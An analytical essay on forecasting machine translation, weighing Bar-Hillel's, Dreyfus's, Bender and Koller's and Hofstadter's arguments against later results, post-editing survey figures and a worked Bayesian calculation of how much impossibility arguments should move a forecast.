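If 5% of translated sentences are wrong and the mistakes fall at random, a 20-sentence letter has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one mistake, and the reader has no way of knowing which sentences are wrong.

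The danger depends on how many mistakes the machine makes and how many of them readers miss. Suppose a crude system gets 40 sentences in 100 wrong, but so badly that readers notice 36 of them. A smooth system gets only five wrong, but readers notice just one. Each leaves four unnoticed mistakes that someone may act on, although the smooth system makes an eighth as many overall. A smooth system that made one mistake in 100 sentences would be safer than either, so enough accuracy does eventually solve the problem. Bar-Hillel's warning applies when machines become fluent before they translate reliably, as neural systems largely did.

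The University of Edinburgh's *Future of AI*, an article from March 2025, reports that people tend to trust clearly worded machine translations even when they are misleading. It also mentions studies in which translation errors in healthcare could have caused serious harm, and reports that machine translation has damaged credible asylum claims. An official who reads a fluent statement with one wrong date in it may decide that the applicant is lying. The article is good evidence that the danger is real, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

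Most people seem to be careful. In a 2022 survey of 1,200 people that the article cites, only about 2% of the translations were for high-stakes purposes such as talking to healthcare workers or the police. If that share is typical, it still amounts to a great deal of text, because people translate billions of words a day with Google Translate alone.

Even readers who know both languages seem to miss mistakes in translations. The bilingual judges in the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations lower once they knew which mistakes to look for. The texts were chosen because they are hard for machines to translate, so the drop would be smaller on ordinary texts. But a patient who can read only the translation is much less able to notice mistakes than a bilingual judge.

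Bar-Hillel proposed that a machine's output should show uncertainty wherever the machine could not settle on a translation. Any single smooth sentence it printed should be "failsafe", a word he took from the group at Harvard, meaning about as reliable as a qualified translator's. Today's services mostly give one fluent version of everything, including passages where the translation is uncertain.

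### Sharing the work

Bar-Hillel's other practical claim was that people and machines should divide the work of translation. He thought a commercial service that did this had a serious chance within a few years, and the obstacles he saw were mostly mundane, such as the cost of typing the text into the machine. Typing might cost half a cent a word, when human translation from Russian cost only one to three cents. He hoped an automatic reader could enter the text for a tenth of the cost of typing. He was too optimistic about the date, since ALPAC found in 1966 that post-edited machine translations cost more than good human ones.

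His long-term forecast was better. He expected machines to do a growing share of the translation work as computers became cheaper and people more expensive, but saw "no good reason to assume" that they would ever do all of it, "certainly not in the near future".

Post-editing is now ordinary work for translators. Slator's *European Translation Survey 2022* found that slightly more than 70% of independent translators used machine translation, half of them only occasionally. More of them saw its improvement as a threat (41%) than as an opportunity (35%). *The status of post-editing in the language industry* reports that the use of post-editing in professional translation businesses rose from just over 30% in 2023 to 40% in 2024 and above 50% in 2025. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 70% for individuals, probably because the surveys counted different things, so the trend is more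 informative than the level. By early 2026, the British trade association ATC found that almost every language company used AI, though how much varied widely.

Few professionals deliver machine output without editing it. In Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025*, between 90% and 98% of respondents who used machine translation or language models did at least some post-editing. GTS Translation's *The State of Machine Translation Post-Editing (MTPE) in 2025* surveyed freelancers, and about 88% of them post-edited regularly or occasionally, according to VoxBooster's *machine translation statistics 2026*. But only 212 of the 3,300 translators contacted replied, and they may not be typical. According to the Edinburgh article, translators now spend more of their time checking quality, many work alone through online platforms with little security, and correcting bad output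 is frustrating.

These surveys all leave out the texts that no professional sees. Published figures for Google Translate differ widely, but even the lower one, from VoxBooster, is roughly a trillion words a month, or about 33 billion a day. If a million translators each translated 5,000 words a day, which is surely generous, they would handle five billion words, or about 15% of that. By volume, most translation is now fully automatic. This is consistent with Bar-Hillel, who wrote that lower quality would do in "very many situations" and confined his advice to work that had to be good.

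The harder case is work that has to be good in a language where machines already match an average translator. Bar-Hillel wanted an editor because the machine alone fell short of that standard, but in these languages it no longer does. Editing may not even help on average, since post-edited translations did not reliably beat the best unedited ones at WMT in 2026. The best remaining reason for an editor is that a machine that is good on average can still make an occasional disastrous mistake, which is also why clients have important human translations checked. Slator reports that customers often went back to human translators after AI working alone failed, though many of its respondents sell human translation. Bar-Hillel's advice therefore still holds for contracts and medical instructions, but it is getting weaker as a general rule for high-quality translation.

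The editor's job has also become harder in one respect. The industry adopted Bar-Hillel's partnership between machine and editor, but built it on the kind of output he had warned against. His editor would have chosen among alternatives the machine printed, and might not have needed to know Russian. Editors now get a fluent page and have to compare it with the original to find the mistakes.

### What the surviving claims have in common

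Each claim that held is limited in a way that Bar-Hillel's demonstration was not. The claim about word-for-word translation and Bar-Hillel's remark that machines would have to learn are about specific methods. ALPAC's verdict covered only the near future. The warning about smooth output applies to text with a certain rate of error, and the case for an editor applies to high-quality work. The limits on perfect translation and on a single correct translation apply to people as much as to machines.

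Bar-Hillel's demonstration was meant to show that no imaginable program could do what thousands of human translators do for a living. He therefore had to identify a difference between people and any possible computer, and he chose knowledge of the world. The impossibility claims that held did not depend on a difference between people and computers.

The impossibility claims that held did so because they concerned either a single method or a limit that applies to human translators too, which also makes them less useful to a forecaster. The failure of word-for-word translation didn't show what other methods would achieve, and a limit shared by humans and machines can't show whether machines will catch up with people. Weaver accepted both kinds of limit in 1949 and still recommended that work begin.

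## How much an impossibility argument should move a forecast

People who read Bar-Hillel's demonstration in 1960 and found no flaw in it still had to decide how far to lower their estimate of the chance of good automatic translation. They had reason to lower it, because good arguments that machines can't do a task are presumably more common when machines will never do it than when they are about to. But lowering it to zero would have been rash, because plausible arguments often turn out to have a false premise. A short calculation gives a figure between zero and their original estimate.

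### The calculation

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that machines will do a certain task within 20 years, and then reads a persuasive argument that they can't. The forecaster now needs to estimate how often an equally persuasive argument would turn up if machines were not going to do the task in that time (say 60%), and how often it would turn up if they were (say 30%).

Now imagine 100 such tasks. Machines will do 70 of them, and 30% of those, or 21, attract an argument this good. So do 60% of the other 30, which is 18. The forecaster is dealing with one of these 39 tasks, and machines will do 21 of them:

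(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.18) ≈ 54%

The argument has lowered the forecast by 16 percentage points. Only the ratio of 60% to 30% matters, so 10% and 5% would give the same answer. The effect also depends on where the forecaster started:

| Ratio | Starting at 30% | Starting at 70% | Starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 95% |
| 2 | 18% | 54% | 90% |
| 5 | 8% | 32% | 79% |
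| 20 | 2% | 10% | 49% |

A ratio of 1 means that the argument is not evidence. That ratio is right if people write clever papers against nearly every hard task, whether or not machines later manage it. It is also right for an argument whose conclusion has little to do with the task. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) discusses an argument that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. That argument allows a program that beats people in every situation people will ever meet, even though it seems to rule out AI.

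Bar-Hillel's argument perhaps deserved a ratio of 2 in 1960. His weakest premise was that no machine could have the necessary knowledge. He based it mainly on the fact that nobody had proposed a way, but people often miss methods that someone else finds later. An argument would deserve a ratio of 5 only if every premise had separate evidence and capable critics had tried and failed to get around the weakest one. Ratios of 20 or more suit arguments that are close to a proof. The argument against strict word-for-word translation deserves far more than 20, but only in a forecast about strict word-for-word programs.

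The deadline complicates this, because an argument that machines will never do a task can be wrong even if they don't do it within 20 years. Suppose the forecaster gives a 70% chance that machines will do the task within 20 years, a 25% chance that they will do it later, and a 5% chance that they never will. If people make such arguments about 60% of impossible tasks and 30% of all others, they make them about (5 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.3) / 30, or 35%, of the tasks that machines don't do in time. The argument should then lower the forecast only from 70% to 67%. An argument for "never" should lower a 20-year forecast by more than this only if such arguments are also more common for tasks that machines will do after the deadline than for tasks they will do before it.

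A forecaster can also easily count one argument several times. If ten philosophers publish versions of it and the forecaster halves the odds for each, the 70% forecast drops to about 0.2%, although there is still only one argument. If the forecaster already knew the argument when settling on 70%, the forecast should stay at 70%.

### Where the numbers might come from

To replace these guesses with evidence, researchers would need a long list of tasks that machines could not do at some past date, chosen without regard to whether machines later did them. For each task, judges who did not know the outcome would rate the best impossibility argument published by that date. The ratio would be the share of tasks machines still have not done that had a strong impossibility argument, divided by the same share for tasks machines later did.

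Whether Bar-Hillel's argument about translation counts as a success depends on the forecast's deadline. It was a success for a 20-year forecast made in 1960 but a failure for a 65-year one, at least for several widely written languages. In 1980 machines were still far from matching a qualified translator.

There seems to be no list of past impossibility arguments and their outcomes. The closest is a collection of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012 that Armstrong and colleagues used, 95 of which gave dates for its arrival. Leaving out dates after 2100, the experts' dates had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27. More than a third of the dated predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were made. These results are a good reason to give little weight to an expert's date, but they don't show how much an impossibility argument should move a forecast.

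Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was wary of drawing strong conclusions even about dates. About 70% of the 65 forecasts in a related collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, or people one blogger had interviewed. These were easy for the collectors to find. Most early papers on AI contained no forecast, and sceptics may have had less reason to write one.

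He also found that the best-known forecasts exaggerate the optimism of their time. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected machines of adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

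Some people at the time judged the prospects of machine translation rather well. In 1963 Claude Shannon wrote that first-rate machine translation would need "some primitive notion, at least, of the meaning" and might take "some time and significant innovation". In 1961 he had suggested that it might require a new type of computer, in which components worked in groups and no single part had an easily described function. This describes a neural network fairly well, though today's networks run on ordinary digital computers. Shannon identified what was missing without concluding that anything was impossible or setting a date.

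Muehlhauser thinks he would probably have come to share Shannon's caution after more than 40 hours of study at the time, but that he might well have believed the optimists if he had spent fewer than 15 hours, mostly talking to them. He can't test this because he already knows how things turned out.

### Dreyfus's critique of 1965

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, attacked AI research in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He predicted that optimism would fade as early successes gave way to unexpected difficulties. He argued that people rely on context and unconscious processes to recognise things, and that computers could not handle the ambiguity of ordinary language.

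All this was true of the programs of the time, which followed explicit rules. Armstrong and colleagues call these predictions "astoundingly prescient". Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's detractors, but after reading the report he found Dreyfus's criticism largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons".

But Dreyfus also wrote that the limit of what computers could do "may be near", and that in the long run researchers should think of "non-digital automata". He did not foresee that researchers would find new methods for the problems he described. The language models that now translate as well as an average professional run on digital computers, so his conclusion was wrong as a claim about digital machines in general.

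How wrong Dreyfus was depends on what he meant. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s. Armstrong and colleagues judge him by his literal wording and disregard his later statement that he had never called AI impossible. Their rule seems right for scoring Dreyfus, because otherwise any author could escape a failed prediction by reinterpreting it. For someone making a forecast in 1965, Muehlhauser's reading was more useful because it identified the well-supported part of the argument.

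An argument that rules out only current methods affects short and long forecasts very differently. In the invented example below, a forecaster in 1965 splits the probability that machines will do some task among the ways they might come to do it. Dreyfus then persuades the forecaster that current methods will fail.

| Deadline | Current methods | New methods | Not done | Chance of success before | Chance after |
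|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 40% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 60 years | 40% | 45% | 15% | 85% | 75% |

The last column leaves out current methods, so the 20-year forecast becomes 10 / (10 + 50), or about 17%, and the 60-year forecast becomes 45 / (45 + 15), or 75%. The argument cuts the 20-year forecast by two thirds but hardly changes the 60-year one.

The figures for new methods are the hardest to estimate, because nobody can list methods that don't exist yet. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere suspects that this problem affects AI forecasts generally. Updating probabilities works well only if the true explanation is one the forecaster is considering, and he points out that most observers failed to predict the rise of large language models. He still thinks giving up on probabilities would be a mistake, since the alternatives may rely even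 more on knowing what is coming. A practical answer is to reserve a fair amount of probability for methods the forecaster hasn't thought of, and more for distant deadlines.

Credentials would have been a poor guide in 1965. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, included Shannon and Minsky and were about as expert as anyone could be. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues observe that, by every reasonable measure, these experts should have been more reliable than Dreyfus, an outsider, but were less so. They add that outsiders are usually wrong too, so the case justifies reading an outsider's argument closely, but not trusting outsiders in general.

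### What AI researchers expected of translation

Surveys of experts can help with the starting forecast, the 70% in the example. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers about when AI would reach 32 milestones. Three of the milestones concerned translation, and 35 to 42 people answered each.

The easiest milestone was for a machine to translate about as well as someone who speaks both languages fluently but has no skill in translating. It had to do this "for most types of text, and for most popular languages", including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Another was to translate speech in a new language "given only unlimited films with subtitles" in that language and the usual training data for other languages. The hardest was to translate a text from "a newly discovered language"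 into English "as well as a team of human experts", after seeing only one other document in both languages, like the Rosetta Stone.

Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares these answers with those from a 2022 repeat of the survey. His dates for 2016 differ slightly from the published ones, probably because he summarised the answers differently. The table gives the year by which respondents gave success a 50% chance.

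| Milestone | 2016 survey (Grace and colleagues) | 2016 survey (Alexander) | 2022 survey (Alexander) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match an untrained bilingual | 2024 | 2023 | 2027 |
| Learn from subtitled films | 2026 | 2026 | 2028 |
| Learn from one bilingual document | 2033 | 2036 | 2032 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a smaller survey from 2019 that asked about "human-level translation". The median estimate was ten years until an even chance of achieving it, but only nine people in this group answered, and their estimates ran from one year to 200. The largest survey, in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the respondents gave all three translation milestones at least an even chance by 2033.

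Machines probably reached the easiest milestone, most likely in 2024 or 2025. By then they were beating professional translations into Czech and Chinese at WMT, and professionals are a higher standard than untrained bilinguals. The date is uncertain because nobody seems to have compared machines with untrained bilinguals, and because "most types of text" is vague. The other two milestones are hard to score because a fair test requires a language absent from the model's training data.

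The 2016 respondents therefore did well on ordinary translation, while the 2022 respondents predicted a date a few years too late, despite having six more years of evidence. Alexander's explanation is that respondents may partly have been reporting how hard a task sounds. Between the surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, which is halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same waiting time. If he is right, the 2016 answer on translation was partly luck.

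Other answers that Alexander checked support this suspicion. In 2022 respondents expected that by 2027 AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, although three judges agreed that a program had already reached that level in 2019. The judges also ruled that ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five milestones that respondents had put four to ten years away.

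Survey forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, respondents asked to name the year for a given probability thought machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 17 years. When respondents were asked for the probability by a given year instead, their answers implied 34 years. A starting forecast taken from a survey may easily be off by more than an impossibility argument should move it.

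### The limits of one famous case

People collect and remember failed predictions of impossibility more than correct ones, so it is risky to generalise from machine translation, where the best-known sceptic turned out to be wrong. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, open their list of predictions with a Boeing engineer's remark that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than one that held ten people.

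Selective quotation can make impossibility arguments seem to fail much more often than they do. Suppose that 80 of 100 such arguments are right, and that people still quote only four of those but ten of the 20 wrong ones. A reader who sees only the quoted arguments would conclude that such arguments fail 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

Translation also had an unusual supply of training data, because institutions such as the Canadian Parliament had already paid for enormous amounts of translated text for reasons unrelated to computers. Few other tasks have a similar supply. Electricians have wired millions of houses without recording each movement alongside a description of the result, and wiring a new house was one of the tasks that respondents in 2023 put more than ten years away. Bar-Hillel's premise that a machine couldn't get the knowledge it needed might hold for much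 longer in a trade like that.

Optimists made mistakes at least as large as the sceptics'. In 1954, Léon Dostert expected working translation within five years. In 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. A forecaster who learned from Bar-Hillel's failure only that sceptics are wrong would have been wrong about translation nearly every time before 1980.

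The same calculation applies to encouraging results. The 1954 public demonstration would have looked about as impressive whether useful translation was five years away or fifty, because its designers had chosen the sentences. Its likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and it should have barely changed anyone's forecast.

### Reasoning from the task itself

If past cases are so limited, a forecaster can also ask what a task requires and whether machines could meet those requirements. Erdil (2025) defends this approach in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. He accepts that extrapolating from recent progress is often better for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For tasks that it can't do at all, he thinks extrapolation leads people to expect a slightly better version of whatever AI is like at the time. For example, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote in an influential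 2013 economics paper that what computers could do depended on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. Bar-Hillel had assumed much the same in 1960, but by 2013 statistical translation had been working without such rules for years.

Erdil starts from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do every mental task people do. He assumes the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so thirty years of learning takes about 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations. Around 2023, AI companies began using more than that to train their largest models, and for most tasks they have at least as much data as a person sees. He concludes that what they lack is a learning method as good as the brain's.

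Erdil argues from the physical limits on computation that evolution used at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find the brain's method. He estimates that AI developers had used a total of between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰, and that this total would grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the search is equally likely to succeed at each power of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, the chance by 2030 is 3/15, or 20%. Erdil halves this in case the model is wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then argues that the real chance is significantly higher, because companies can make up for a worse method with more computation.

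The result depends heavily on assuming that every power of ten is equally likely, and there is little evidence for that. But the reasoning does rule out some answers. Anyone who gives human-level AI almost no chance has to explain what the brain has that a computer can't be given, and Bar-Hillel tried to do so and failed. He also reasoned from first principles about a task. He was largely right about what translation requires but wrong about whether a machine could get it, which suggests that this kind of reasoning is more reliable on the first question than on the second.

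Forecasters who start from what AI can do now reach much more modest conclusions. Erdil's example is the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by only 0.7% over ten years. Roughly, Acemoglu multiplied the share of American work that language models might affect (20%), the share of that work worth automating (23%) and the cost saving (15%). Erdil finds this estimate reasonable for a better version of existing language models, but he expects a larger effect because he thinks that within ten years AI will do many tasks it could not do at all in 2025.

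People who accept Erdil's method can still reach very different forecasts. If AI makes the search for better learning methods a thousand times more productive, the search covers six powers of ten by 2030 instead of three, and the 20% becomes 40%. If the main obstacle is a lack of something that faster research can't supply, such as data on physical work, the figure hardly changes.

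## Present arguments that language models lack meaning or understanding

In 1971 Bar-Hillel reported wide agreement that a machine could translate well only if it understood the text. People now make similar arguments about language models. Most of these arguments conclude both that the system doesn't understand language and that it will fail at some task. The second conclusion follows from the first only with the extra premise that the task requires understanding.

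If a machine does a task that someone predicted it couldn't do without understanding, either it understands or the task never required understanding. Someone who prefers the second explanation can still claim that the machine doesn't understand, even though their forecast was wrong.

The extra premise failed in chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in readers' comments on *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he had been persuaded by Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion. Hearst had pointed out that the best players recognise kinds of position, while programs search through huge numbers of moves, and argued that programs would therefore never match the best people. In 1997 IBM's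 Deep Blue beat the world champion using this kind of search, and Hofstadter later admitted he had been "dead wrong". Hearst was right about how people play, but that was weak evidence that there was no other way to play well.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The best-known recent argument comes from Bender and Koller (2020). In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), they argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn its meaning. The paper won a prize at a leading computational linguistics conference. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the dispute began with a blog post and a long Twitter exchange in 2018.

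Bender and Koller define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, which they write as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention that a speaker can use it to convey. For example, one pair joins "Open the window!" to the wish that someone open an actual window. They define understanding as getting from e to i. A language model's training text contains many expressions but none of the intentions, so Bender and Koller conclude that the text doesn't carry enough information for the model to learn the pairs.

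They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands. But it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

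Bender and Koller think the octopus could probably manage small talk. If A described a new coconut catapult and asked for suggestions, the octopus could reply "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say a lot, and A might be satisfied. But they expect the octopus to fail if A, chased by a bear, grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, because a useful answer requires connecting words to real objects.

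### Whether text is enough to learn meaning

If meaning is defined as a link to things outside language, it follows almost directly that text alone doesn't contain it. But data can carry information about things they don't contain. Astronomers, for example, work out what stars are made of from their light. Bender and Koller reply that recovering intentions from text is hopeless without some way to test guesses about them.

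One of the better objections comes from machine translation. Since about 2018, researchers have built systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated sentences. This is possible partly because words are related in similar ways in both languages. In French, as in English, the word for "dog" tends to appear near the word for "bark". Bender and Koller concede that if these systems became as accurate as ones that learn from translations, that would cast doubt on their conclusion. They add that it might instead mean that "accurate machine translation does not actually require a system to understand" the sentences.

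This concession gives up the premise that Bar-Hillel reported in 1971, so people who accept Bender and Koller's argument have no particular reason to expect bad translations. The success of today's language models doesn't settle the matter, because their training text includes translations. A text paired with its translation indicates that the two mean the same thing, and Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn some meaning from data that specify such relations.

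The objection is also limited, because matching English words to French ones connects words only to other words. An octopus that had mastered both languages still couldn't pick out the coconut from a row of objects unless it could link words to things in some other way, as Quine's linguist could at least try to do by looking at the rabbit.

Others object that the argument doesn't apply to current systems. Many language models also learn from captioned pictures and from people's ratings of their answers. Bender and Koller accept that pictures and records of successful conversations can teach some meaning. Their claim is therefore limited to systems trained only on text, and it leaves open how much meaning a system trained on more than text can learn.

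### What happened to the predictions

Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", because it can't connect what it produces to the world. When critics suggested that enough text might let the octopus keep giving sensible answers, Bender and Koller replied that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

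This reply has the same flaw as Bar-Hillel's example of the eight chairs. A learner that has picked up a general rule can handle an unlimited number of new cases without memorising any of them.

Addition is the clearest example. Bender and Koller had GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continue the words "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. But in May 2020, two months before their paper was presented, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which also learned only by predicting text, could add two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy and three-digit numbers with 80% after a few worked examples. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17, so the model can't simply have memorised the answers.

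The other tests are less clear:

| Test | Expected of a system with only text | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Complete "Three plus five equals" | Failure | GPT-3 solved harder sums in 2020 |
| Advise someone chased by a bear | Useless advice | Current chatbots give sensible advice, but most have learned from more than text |
| Work out what a Java program prints | Failure | Current models often succeed, but published code includes tests that state inputs and outputs |
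| Point to the "cute" thing in a photograph | Failure | No fair test, because models that accept photographs have learned from captioned ones |

GPT-2 did badly on the bear test, suggesting at one point to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. But the bear is a poor test of whether a system connects words to things, because people have written a lot of advice about bears that a model can reuse. The octopus, by contrast, had read only two people's messages about their daily lives. Bender and Koller say that the amount of text makes no difference to their argument. This may be right about meaning as they define it but is wrong about behaviour, since GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 mainly in its size and the amount of text it learned from.

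To show that a model without meaning will fail, these arguments would need a task whose answer leaves no trace in any text. Pointing at a coconut is such a task for a system without a camera. Translation is unlikely to provide one, because the input and output are both text, and people have already written a lot about most of what others want translated.

Bender and Koller had better evidence for a more modest claim, that a model can score well using shallow methods. For example, the language model BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but dropped to chance when researchers added versions of the questions with one part negated. The corrected scores on Winograd schemas also support this claim.

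### His towels and her towels

Hofstadter (2018), in *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, started from actual mistakes. He had the program translate a short remark into French. The remark describes a couple who own two of everything: "his car and her car, his towels and her towels", and finally his library and one called only "hers".

French words for "his" and "her" agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so Google translated both "his car" and "her car" as *sa voiture*. The result reads as "his car and his car" or "her car and her car". The same happened with the towels, and "hers", which referred to one library, became plural. A human translator would notice the lost contrast and restore it, perhaps with *sa voiture à lui et sa voiture à elle*.

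Hofstadter's explanation was that the program only processed words and had no ideas about couples, houses or anything else. A friend suggested that a database a million or a billion times larger might fix this. Hofstadter disagreed, because "lack of ideas is the root of all the problems" in machine translation.

He added that nothing in principle prevents a machine from having ideas, and he called the opposite view "facile nonsense". But he thought machines would translate jokes, novels and poems superbly only once they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people are, which he believed was "extremely far away". He was making a conditional claim and a forecast with no date.

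Hofstadter's description of Google Translate's quality in 2018 was fair. *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), a critical reply, concedes that the program didn't usually match even good human translators. But his standard was higher than that of Bar-Hillel, who asked only that a program match an average professional translator. Hofstadter also tested the program on a passage of literary Chinese and compared the result with his own translation, which native speakers had checked. Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* sums up his complaint as saying that the program was not as good as Hofstadter himself.

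Hofstadter's diagnosis doesn't establish his forecast. Even if the program lost the contrast between the towels because it had no ideas, a system without ideas might preserve it by learning from other French texts that writers add *à lui* and *à elle* when they contrast two owners. To support the forecast, Hofstadter would have had to show that this kind of learning can't produce good translation, but his examples came from one program at one date.

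Nobody seems to have published a careful test of the towel sentences on later systems. A success now would be weak evidence, because the sentences have been on the web since 2018. A commenter on *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* reports that GPT-4 correctly answered some of Hofstadter's other trick questions, but gives no details. The WMT results are much better evidence, and they count against his forecast for ordinary prose. However, three leading systems still mistranslated two male nurses as women in 2026.

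### How Hofstadter changed his mind

In August 2022, for *Wacky Jabber*, an essay in Inference, Hofstadter tried a harder test. He gave Google Translate, DeepL and the Chinese service Baidu a paragraph of nonsense he had invented to look like Swedish. He would have translated one phrase as "it blubbed untwickly", but Google gave "it remained undisturbed" and DeepL gave "it leaded uncomfortably". The services had apparently treated the invented words as misspellings of real ones. He granted that such programs had improved "by leaps and bounds", but took the results as proof that they had no notion of meaning.

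The experiment reveals a real weakness, since a human translator would have told the client that the text was gibberish. But a translation service can only return a translation of whatever it receives. A fairer test would let the system comment on the text, as a chatbot can.

Less than a year later, Hofstadter said in an interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, that some of his core beliefs were "collapsing". He listed better translation among the causes, along with chess, Go and answers to difficult questions. He had expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years, but now part of him thought it might take five years and another part thought twenty. He was especially surprised that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He had private doubts earlier, and in 2014 he told a group of Google engineers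 that he was "terrified".

That surprise concerned self-reference, a system's ability to represent itself, which is another supposed requirement for intelligence. Many readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* concluded that intelligence depends on it. Aaronson (2026), who was one of them, observes in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are well-defined enough to judge, and that nobody had to build self-reference into them. They can discuss themselves well, but this ability emerged from training. Either intelligence doesn't need self-reference, or systems can acquire it without anyone designing it. Similarly, nobody had to build in the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought machine translation would need.

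Hofstadter still objected to machine translation, but no longer mainly because of its quality. In *Learn a Foreign Language Before It's Too Late*, published in The Atlantic in July 2023, he complained that blunders were still common, but his main charge was that even a translation without them is "slick but soulless". He gave the example of condolence letters he had written in Italian to a friend's family in Italy. They took him two or three times as long as they would have in English, and he felt that the words were his own in a way that a program's could never be. He may well be right, and better software would not change that.

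### The task of translating and the responsibility of a translator

In 2023 the journal *AI & Society* published a direct defence of Bar-Hillel that covers language models. It begins with what it calls the computational dilemma. A translator, human or machine, can either store more knowledge to cope with ambiguous words, which adds complexity, uses more resources and does more damage to the environment, or store less and be worse at working out what words mean. With 7,000 languages, there are 7,000 × 6,999 / 2, or 24,496,500, pairs to cover.

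This is a trade-off, not an impossibility, as the author partly admits by noting that human translators somehow overcome it. The article cites an estimate that a brain can hold about 2.5 petabytes, and the parameters of the language model Kimi K2 take up less than a thousandth of that. The number of language pairs is also less of a problem than it seems, because a single network can learn many languages and translate between any two of them. The costs are real, but they support at most an economic argument against machine translation.

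The article also distinguishes the task of translating from the responsibility of a translator. Machines can take over the task if their translations are grammatical and convey the meaning well enough. But the article argues that they should do so only if they understand both languages, because people can't trust a translator who doesn't. It concludes that we have no reliable way to tell whether a machine understands, and therefore have good grounds not to automate translation fully, however well machines perform.

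No test of quality could count against the argument up to this point, but the article also contains a forecast. Its author uses the octopus example to argue that text probably can't capture all the complexity of the world, so "the gaps will eventually reveal themselves". They surely will, but human translators have gaps in their knowledge too. To show that machines will remain worse than people, the author would need evidence that machines' gaps cause more or worse mistakes than people's gaps do.

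The article has little evidence of that. One example is a rule-based system that chooses the right meaning of "pen" by assuming that containers don't go inside writing pens. It would fail on a pen refill, which is a container that does. This is a good objection to the rule. The author mentions, as evidence against language models, that ChatGPT sometimes produces nonsense or false statements, but doesn't compare its translations with anyone else's. The author also points out that people still edit machine output. That was true of much professional work in 2023, but unedited machine translations beat human reference translations in several languages in 2025.

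The argument about responsibility is stronger. A good record can be enough for trust, since people trust calculators without believing they understand numbers, but a client may want more from a translator than a low error rate. A good translator notices when the original has a mistake, asks what an unclear phrase means, and can be blamed for a harmful error. Researchers can test whether a machine notices and asks. In the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, language models seldom predicted their own mistakes, which suggests they were not yet good at knowing when to ask. Blame is a legal matter, and a translation company could accept it for a machine's work whether or not the machine understands anything.

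Hofstadter expressed a related worry in a passage that appears in The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023). He called it "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities on the world. The warning is sound even for a system that is usually right.

### Claims about understanding that predict nothing

Some arguments that machines lack understanding make no claim about how well they perform. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a room in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules in books. He assumed from the start that the answers were perfect, so people outside would think they came from someone who understands Chinese. He still concluded that nothing in the room understands it.

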